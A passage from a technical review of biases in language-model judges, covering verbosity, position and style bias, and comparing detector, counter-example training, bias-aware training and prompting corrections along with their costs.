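Yang and colleagues started with 500 items for each of four biases, each item in a clean and a biased version. For verbosity bias, the clean version paired a correct worked solution averaging 103 tokens with a wrong one averaging 139. The biased version cut the correct solution to its final answer, about 2 tokens. For position bias, they swapped the order of the answers. For bandwagon bias, they added a claim that 90% of people preferred the wrong answer. For sentiment bias, they made the right answer sound gloomy and the wrong ones cheerful.

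A verdict counted as biased if the judge was right on the clean version and wrong on the biased one. A larger reasoning model then explained why each verdict was or wasn't biased. Only explanations whose conclusions matched the label were kept, which left about 1,670 examples for training detectors with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. When a detector finds bias, the judge reads its analysis and decides again. This repeats until the detector finds no bias or the cycle reaches a fixed limit.

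Across eight judges, the 8-billion-parameter detector raised accuracy by an average of 37.2 points on verbosity, 9.9 on bandwagon bias and 8.5 on sentiment bias. Position consistency, which counts only pairs that the judge got right in both orders, rose by 7.2 points. Prompting Llama-3.1-70B to avoid the biases barely helped, raising its verbosity score from 56.2% to 57.6%, compared with 94.0% when it used the detector.

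Some of the gain seems to come from the detector solving the problems rather than removing bias. With the detector's help, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the biased verbosity pairs rose from 20.2% to 92.0%, but it judged only 44.0% of items correctly in both their biased and clean versions. Since it was wrong on just 8% of the biased pairs, it can have been right on at most 52% of the clean ones, where guessing would give 50%. Removing a length bias should only bring a judge up to its accuracy on clean pairs, but this judge scored at least 40 points higher on the biased ones. The detector's base model had been trained for reasoning, and it probably did much of the mathematics itself.

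Reading a bias detector's comparison of the answers helped GPT-4o much more than knowing only whether the detector suspected bias. The detector's yes-or-no label alone raised GPT-4o's verbosity accuracy from 71.6% to 76.4%, while the full analysis raised it to 91.2%.

Yang and colleagues built a set in which the longer answer was always correct, to check that the detector hadn't merely learned to treat long answers as suspect. A version trained only on yes-or-no labels scored zero, while the one trained on explanations still performed well. The same check would have been useful for Yin and colleagues' prompts.

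The smaller detector helped much less on outside benchmarks. It raised average accuracy from 68.1% to 69.1% on LLMBar's verbosity test and from 70.5% to 72.6% on JudgeBench's verbosity test. The 14-billion-parameter version reached 79.2% and 77.3% on the same tests. Yin and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter version, so their comparison may understate how well the method works.

Even so, it lowered accuracy by up to 2.6 points in five of the nine combinations involving biases it hadn't been trained on. Yin and colleagues attribute this to poor transfer from the four training biases. But its worst result was on position bias, one of those four. It lowered position consistency for all three judges, and Gemma's fell from 83.7% to 60.4%.

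The likely problem is that position bias can't be seen in a single verdict. The detector reads the answers in only one order, so it can't check what the judge would have chosen in the other. It can only compare the answers itself and label the verdict biased if its own preference differs. On open-ended chat answers, a small model's preference may also depend on the order, and a judge that follows it becomes less consistent. Self-critique has the same limitation, but the judges used for it here were stronger.

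### Training the judge on counter-examples

A builder with an open model can train the judge itself. *OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) adds training pairs in which the rejected answer looks better than it is. Park and colleagues made 8,504 of these pairs. For 3,062 of them, GPT-4 wrote an instruction similar to the original and answered that instead. Its polished answer became the rejected one, and a plainer answer to the original instruction became the chosen one. For the other 5,442, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote an answer with a deliberate flaw, such as a fluent description of the kookaburra as native to Korea. The researchers discarded any pair that two existing judges both got right, which left only the more deceptive ones.

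They added these pairs to about 268,000 ordinary preference pairs and trained Llama-3-8B as a judge. On 80 handmade test pairs covering six biases, each judged in both orders, accuracy was 66.3% after training on the ordinary pairs alone and 85.0% after training on both sets. The largest gain was on *empty reference bias*. In these test pairs, a user asks for a summary but forgets to include the text, and one answer points this out while the other summarises a text that doesn't exist. Accuracy on these pairs rose from 34.6% to 92.3%.

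Agreement with human labels on MT-Bench also rose, from 73.7% to 77.9%, and swapping the order of the answers changed the judge's verdict less often. These results are better evidence of reduced bias than gains on planted biases alone. Park and colleagues aimed their training pairs at kinds of error instead of particular biases, so the gains on all six biases also suggest some transfer.

A reward model trained on the same pairs had more mixed results. Its accuracy on length bias doubled from 41.2% to 82.4%, but it got worse on three of the other biases. A reward model scores each answer separately, so swapping the answers in a pair adds no information, and the effective sample is about a dozen pairs per bias. Two of the three losses were a single pair each. The third was four pairs out of twelve, on *familiar knowledge bias*, where a judge favours a well-known fact over what the user asked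 for. Zhou and colleagues would class that as a plain error rather than a bias.

Counter-examples can also teach a judge the opposite bias, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-4 wrote 88% of the rejected answers in OffsetBias, while the chosen answers came from various models. A judge could therefore do well on these pairs by learning to reject GPT-4's style. That may restore some balance in a dataset where GPT-4 wrote most of the chosen answers, but otherwise the judge could become biased against GPT-4. Park and colleagues recommend using the pairs only alongside other data.

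### Training on each bias by name

Zhou and colleagues' *bias-aware training* targets twelve biases. For most, GPT-4o writes extra rejected answers that contain subtle errors and strongly display one feature, such as length or flattery. It then checks that the chosen answer is still better. For the rest, such as position and bandwagon bias, a program changes the order of the answers or adds a misleading cue.

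A judge that writes out its verdicts first imitates GPT-4o's reasoning on 100 examples of each bias. Reinforcement learning then gives it a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and subtracts 0.5 for a malformed one. A reward model trains on a group of answers with this loss:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{r(x,\,y_c)/\tau}}{e^{r(x,\,y_c)/\tau} + e^{r(x,\,y_r)/\tau} + \sum_i e^{r(x,\,\tilde y_i)/\tau}}$$

Here $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the original chosen and rejected answers, $\tilde y_i$ are the extra rejected answers, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in score. With no extra answers and $\tau = 1$, this is the usual reward-model loss without its margin. Each extra answer adds a term to the denominator, so to lower the loss the model must also score the chosen answer above the deceptive ones.

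Lost verdicts, in the table, are the share of previously correct verdicts that became wrong after the researchers planted a bias.

| Judge | Training | Lost verdicts | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, biased pairs | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, written verdicts | ordinary | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% | 53.4% |
| | OffsetBias | 20.5% | 74.8% | 66.9% | 51.4% |
| | bias-aware | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% | 49.7% |
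| Qwen2.5-7B, reward model | ordinary | 33.3% | 77.0% | 56.9% | 60.9% |
| | OffsetBias | 29.6% | 77.4% | 60.9% | 61.4% |
| | bias-aware | 12.2% | 75.5% | 80.5% | 58.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward model | ordinary | 31.2% | 79.8% | 60.0% | 60.6% |
| | OffsetBias | 27.7% | 78.4% | 63.5% | 60.0% |
| | bias-aware | 9.3% | 77.2% | 83.7% | 56.6% |

Bias-aware training cut lost verdicts by about half in one judge and by roughly two thirds in the others. OffsetBias helped far less, but its test was harder because Park and colleagues had not designed it around these twelve biases. Zhou and colleagues trained and tested on the same twelve, so their results don't show whether bias-aware training protects against biases outside that set.

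All three bias-aware judges were 5.0 to 6.5 points more accurate on the biased pairs than on the originals. A judge that ignored the planted features should do about equally well on both. These judges may have learned that a long or flattering answer is probably the wrong one, which would make the biased pairs easier for them. Gemini's filtering of the rewritten pairs could explain part of the difference. But judges given ordinary training were less accurate on the biased pairs than on the originals, so some overcorrection seems likely.

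The training also lowered JudgeBench scores by 2.6 to 4.0 points in all three judges compared with ordinary training. Style gives judges little help on that benchmark because the same model wrote both answers in each pair. The other general benchmarks showed small losses for the judge that writes out verdicts and mostly small gains for the reward models.

More bias-aware data didn't help. The Qwen judge with written verdicts had the lowest share of lost verdicts when trained on one bias-aware pair for every four ordinary ones. Using equal numbers of each raised that share slightly, to 11.9%, and lowered agreement on RMB, a general preference benchmark, from 60.7% to 53.2%.

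### Preferences inherited from a teacher

Training can also introduce a bias. Developers often build a cheap judge by training a small model on a stronger model's verdicts and written comments. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that the small judge can inherit a preference for its teacher's answers. (They are not the team behind LLM-jp-4.)

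Liu and colleagues tested for inherited preference on OffsetBias pairs whose worse answer came from GPT-4. Before any training as a judge, the small model Mistral-7B picked the better answer in 32.2% of these pairs. That fell to 18.2% after training on GPT-4's verdicts and comments, and to 26.9% after training on GPT-3.5's. All three scores are below chance because Park and colleagues had selected pairs that fool judges. A judge can be fooled by a polished error without favouring GPT-4, so the absolute scores are weak evidence of inherited preference. The gap between the two trained judges is better evidence. It shrank but remained when Liu and colleagues trained only on pairs where both teachers chose the same answer, which suggests that the preference passes through the comments as well as the verdicts.

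Their correction adds a second model, the assistant, which doesn't share the teacher's preference. They first train a small model with DPO on pairs where the teacher and assistant agree. They use this model to estimate how much better each chosen answer is than the rejected one, and drop the pairs with a small margin. The assistant then lists the serious flaws in both answers and rewrites the teacher's comment to account for them. Finally, they train the judge on the corrected data.

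With GPT-3.5 as the assistant, accuracy on the OffsetBias pairs rose from 18.2% to 39.1%. Filtering the labels alone gave 27.4%, and rewriting the comments alone gave 33.5%. Agreement with people on MT-Bench rose slightly, from 70.0% to 71.5%. The OffsetBias accuracy depended heavily on the cutoff for dropping pairs. A cutoff of 5 gave the 39.1%, while cutoffs of 0 and 10 gave 27.7% and 23.9%.

With the small model Qwen2.5-7B as the assistant, the figure was 37.3%. Training on Qwen's own verdicts and comments, without any GPT-4 data, gave 36.0%. Changing the teacher was therefore enough to get most of the reduction in bias. The full method mainly added accuracy elsewhere, such as 60.8% instead of 56.5% on human-labelled pairs from Chatbot Arena.

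Using an assistant could have replaced the judge's preference for GPT-4 with a preference for the assistant. Liu and colleagues checked for this on MT-Bench pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5 and found no added preference for GPT-3.5. They used only GPT-4 as the teacher, so it is unknown how strongly judges inherit the preferences of other teachers, such as Claude or DeepSeek.

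## Does correcting one bias leave the others alone?

Most tests of a correction measure only the bias it targets, though Liu and colleagues checked whether their assistant had replaced one preference with another. A fuller test would apply several corrections to the same judges and measure several biases before and after each one. Soumik's 2026 paper *Judging the Judges*, the source of the padded and shortened pairs described earlier, comes closest to such a test.

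Soumik compared a plain prompt with eight corrections on five judges from four companies. One correction had the judge read each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if the verdicts disagreed. Another gave the judge a rubric for scoring each answer on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. A third told the judge to reason step by step before deciding, and a fourth took a majority vote over three samples from one judge. A combined procedure used the rubric and step-by-step reasoning in both orders.

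Agreement with people was measured on 400 MT-Bench pairs and 200 LLMBar pairs, and bias on 375 controlled pairs, for most of which the right verdict is a tie. A judge's bias score is the share of pairs where it picks the answer with a given feature, such as extra length, minus the share where it picks the other answer. A score of +1 means the judge always picks the answer with the feature, and 0 means it has no overall preference.

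### Style was the largest bias

The style bias test compared two answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with headings, bullets and bold type. With the plain prompt, style bias ranged from +0.10 for GPT-4o to +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Verbosity bias ranged from −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4 to +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B. Position bias was at most 0.04.

To test whether people also prefer formatting, Soumik and a volunteer each chose between the two versions in 30 of the style pairs. They picked the formatted version 57% of the time and agreed with each other on only 53% of pairs. GPT-4o was close to the two readers, picking it 53% of the time, while four other judges picked it 73% to 97% of the time. Two people is a very small sample, but the gap between them and the Gemini judges is too large for sample size to explain.

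Formatting bias also varies with the subject of the question. Claude scored +1.00 on mathematics and on factual questions, and 0.00 on creative writing. GPT-4o preferred plain prose for creative writing, at −0.45. Each score is based on ten questions, so only the broad pattern is reliable. Formatting may make technical answers easier to read, as Soumik concedes. A fixed penalty on formatting could therefore cancel the bias on mathematics but create the opposite bias on stories, which is the same problem that a fixed penalty on length has.

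For technical material, Soumik advises putting both answers into the same format before judging. A program can do this without another model call, though stripping the layout from code or a worked solution could remove something the reader needs.

Judges can also favour a confident tone. *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker* (2026) reports that a judge picked the assertive answer over an equally correct hedged one in 1,276 of 1,280 pairs. When the judge marked answers one at a time, its accuracy was 99.8% and the hedged answers did no worse. An earlier pilot had suggested a large penalty for hedging in single-answer marking too, but the penalty mostly disappeared once the researchers repaired faulty templates in several languages. Single-answer marking avoids the bias in this case by giving both answers the same mark, so a dataset builder gets no preference to train on.

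### Position bias had not gone away

The position score of 0.04 comes from pairs of identical answers, which are a poor test, so the MT-Bench verdicts are more informative. When Soumik had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge in both orders, ties rose from 12 to 54. Verdicts for the first answer fell by 34 and verdicts for the second by 8, so most of the verdicts that changed when the order was swapped had favoured the answer shown first.

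The other judges show the same tendency, with falls of 28 and 6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 22 and 11 for Claude, 48 and 30 for GPT-4o, and 30 and 23 for Llama. Some of this is random variation between runs, but the pattern still suggests a mild preference for the first answer on pairs that differ.

### Agreement rose, and so did the preference for length

The combined procedure raised Claude's agreement with people on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%. It also changed Claude's verbosity bias from −0.12 to +0.14. The table gives the verbosity scores for all five judges.

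| Judge | Plain prompt | Reasoning | Reasoning and rubric, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |

The average rises from +0.18 to +0.33, and reasoning alone raises it to +0.30. Yet reasoning reduced style bias, with Claude's score falling from 0.68 to 0.49. This may be because a judge that lists each answer's merits pays less attention to layout but finds more to list in the longer answer. The rubric could also contribute to the rise, because completeness and depth of reasoning both tend to increase with length.

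Each score in the table comes from 50 pairs, so its standard error can be as large as 0.14. Claude's change could come from as few as seven pairs, and GPT-4o's from eight. The stronger evidence is that four of the five judges moved in the same direction.

The longer answers may also have won more often partly because they were better. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote them by expanding short answers, and an expansion can add useful detail by accident. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the expanded answer was shorter than the original. Soumik kept those pairs and counted the original as the longer answer, so a judge that preferred the longer answer in those pairs was probably not rewarding padding.

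The gain in agreement varied just as much between judges. The next table reports agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, so guessing would score 0 and perfect agreement would score 1.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Both orders | Rubric | Reasoning | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.455 | 0.480 | 0.457 | 0.459 | 0.463 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.358 | 0.380 | 0.388 | 0.445 | 0.522 |
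| GPT-4o | 0.440 | 0.485 | 0.427 | 0.456 | 0.473 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.440 | 0.503 | 0.480 | 0.457 | 0.529 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.416 | 0.502 | 0.451 | 0.449 | 0.549 |

Judging in both orders worked slightly better alone than with the other two corrections added for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. GPT-4o fared worst under the combined procedure, which corrected 42 of its verdicts but made 39 correct ones wrong, a net gain of three pairs in 400. The procedure also gave GPT-4o a noticeable verbosity bias, where it had almost none before.

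The instruction to reason made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which already reasons before answering. Without the instruction, its verdicts on MT-Bench were 214 for the first answer, 174 for the second and 12 ties; with it, they were 213, 175 and 12. Most current judges also reason by default, so the gains and side effects of this instruction may be largely limited to older models.

### Why swapping helped on MT-Bench and hurt on LLMBar

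Judging in both orders raised agreement on MT-Bench for every judge, but lowered GPT-4o's agreement on LLMBar from 73.4% to 62.3%. The difference comes from how the two benchmarks treat ties, not from the judge becoming less able to recognise a good answer.

Under the tie rule, swapping can turn a winner into a tie but can't correct a wrong winner. Apart from random variation between runs, any gain in agreement must come from pairs that people also called ties. People called ties on 97 of the 400 MT-Bench pairs (24%), while every judge except Claude did so on only 3% or 4%, so extra ties could raise those judges' agreement a lot. LLMBar requires a winner for every pair, so each new tie counts as an error.

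A builder who drops the ties needs to know how accurate the remaining labels are, which neither agreement figure gives. For Llama, the published MT-Bench counts allow a rough estimate. Swapping raised its ties from 14 to 67. It made 26 verdicts newly right and 14 newly wrong, so the 53 extra ties divide up like this:

- 26 pairs that people had called ties
- 14 pairs where Llama had picked the right winner
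- 13 pairs where it had picked the wrong one

Llama had been right on about half of the dropped pairs where people named a winner, no better than guessing. The share of its remaining labels that match a human winner rises by about six points, to between 70% and 74%. Most of that rise comes from dropping pairs that people considered equal, and accuracy on pairs with a human winner rises by only three or four points. Gemini 2.5 Flash's 34 extra ties are too few to explain its 43 changed results, so its first-order verdicts must have varied between runs, and Llama's may have too.

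GPT-4o's drop on LLMBar could also hide an improvement in the labels that remain once ties are removed. If GPT-4o called no ties before the swap, the remaining labels are more accurate than the original ones as long as more than 15% of the pairs became ties. On MT-Bench, 21% of its verdicts were ties after the swap. At the same rate on LLMBar, the remaining labels would be 79% accurate.

To settle this for dataset builders, the study would need to report three things for each correction and benchmark: how many pairs became ties, how accurate the judge was on the rest, and how often the chosen answer was the longer or more heavily formatted one among the pairs that remained. The last figure matters because the bias scores count ties as neutral. With no ties, a verbosity score of +0.14 means that the longer answer wins 57% of the time. If the judge calls 60% of pairs ties and the builder drops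 them, the longer answer wins 67.5% of what is left, from the same score. (As calculated earlier, the swap filter can also double a length preference in log-odds.)

Ties can't explain Claude's gain from reasoning. With the plain prompt, Claude called 98 ties, almost exactly as many as people did, but had the lowest agreement of the five judges. Many of those ties must therefore have been on the wrong pairs. With reasoning, it called 14 ties and agreement rose to 65.3%. Even if all 14 were correct, Claude picked the right winner at least 247 times, compared with at most 232 with the plain prompt. Reasoning would give a builder more labels from the same pairs (386 instead of 302) and more correct labels.

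### How far to trust the study

Soumik worked alone and ran the experiments between April and June 2025 on models that their developers have since replaced. An earlier version of the paper reported that all five judges preferred shorter answers. For the current version, Soumik identified the longer answer by its length instead of its place in the pair, and found that Llama and both Gemini models preferred longer answers. One of the main claims listed in the current version still describes the old result.

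The paper is also inconsistent about how many improvements are statistically significant. Testing 20 combinations of judge and correction will produce some apparent successes by chance, so Soumik used the Holm-Bonferroni method, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. The abstract reports that three improvements pass: the combined procedure for Claude and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and reasoning for Claude. Elsewhere, the paper reports two. The discrepancy seems to come from using two statistical tests. Claude's gain from reasoning has a p-value of 0.0009 in one and 0.004 in the other, and the third-strongest result needs a p-value of about 0.0028 or lower to pass.

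Three of the eight corrections were a panel of judges from different families, a reference answer, and a larger combination of methods. Soumik ran all three, but their results are missing from the appendix that should contain them. The paper also omits the self-preference scores from the newest controlled pairs. The paper therefore provides no evidence on whether a panel that reduces self-preference increases verbosity bias.

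### Other tests on the same judges

Vaugrante and Hagendorff found a different kind of side effect in the marking test described earlier, in which ten newer models each marked 600 answers. The models were right 96.5% of the time on average, and more detailed instructions rarely changed that. But the share of their errors that came from accepting a wrong answer, instead of rejecting a right one, fell by 28.9 percentage points. The detailed prompt made the judges stricter without making them noticeably more accurate. At that accuracy a judge makes only about 21 errors in 600 answers, so the change amounts to about six answers per judge. (The answer key is also partly the judges' own consensus, which would flatter their accuracy.)

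Reducing the models' reasoning effort from medium to low affected neither accuracy nor leniency. This fits the result for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although marking an answer against a key is easier than choosing between two open-ended replies.

Combining corrections can also change how much each one helps. Ma and colleagues added a judge corrected with PINE, an existing debiasing method, to their debates and to their meta-judge procedure. This reduced bias in the debates but helped less with the meta-judge, which had less bias to begin with. Interference is clearer in Yin and colleagues' comparison, where the trained critic improved verdicts on padded answers but made position consistency worse.

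A small set of human labels can reduce error more than extra judges can. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a project at the National University of Singapore, used the same 14 judges to compare majority voting and a minority veto with a regression that estimates each judge's bias. The regression was calibrated on five human-labelled datasets, and its largest error was 1.2%, half that of the best 14-model ensemble. But the project estimated models' overall quality, so its result doesn't show that the regression would correct labels on individual pairs.

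All of these comparisons measure biases the researchers already had in mind. *Auditing the Judge*, presented at ICML 2026, criticises earlier work for relying on lists of known biases and proposes finding biases by comparing judges' evaluations with those of humans instead.

### What the combinations cost

The number of model calls per pair grows quickly, because judging in both orders doubles the calls and a panel multiplies them again.

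| Procedure | Calls per pair |
|---|---|
| One verdict in random order, with or without a rubric, reasoning, a bias warning or a length instruction | 1 |
| Both orders, with or without reasoning and a rubric | 2 |
| Three samples from one judge | 3 |
| Self-critique, one order | 3 |
| Reference answer, both orders | 3 |
| Panel of three, both orders | 6 |
| Panel of three with a reference answer, both orders | 7 |
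| Panel of three with self-critique, both orders | 18 |

The reference rows include one call to write the reference, and a builder can reuse that reference for other pairs from the same prompt. Correcting for length after the verdicts are in takes no calls. Calls to a judge that writes out its reasoning cost more than calls to one that replies with a single letter, because the first produces far more text.

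Soumik's combined procedure cost about $0.001 per pair with Gemini 2.5 Flash and $0.015 with Claude Sonnet 4, including both calls. Labelling 100,000 pairs would cost about $100 with Gemini or $1,500 with Claude. Getting 100,000 labels after dropping ties would cost about $120 or $1,700 if ties were as common as on MT-Bench. Close pairs from a single model would probably produce more ties and raise the cost further. A panel of three judges at these prices would triple the cost.

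Gemini 2.5 Flash also agreed with people slightly more often than Claude under the combined procedure (71.0% compared with 69.5%), though a difference of six pairs in 400 is well within chance. Its verbosity bias was +0.36, compared with +0.14 for Claude, so the $1,400 saving may come with a stronger bias towards long answers across the labels the builder keeps. Checking for this with 200 trusted anchors would cost $75, at the rate Wang and colleagues gave of $30 for labelling 80 pairs by hand.
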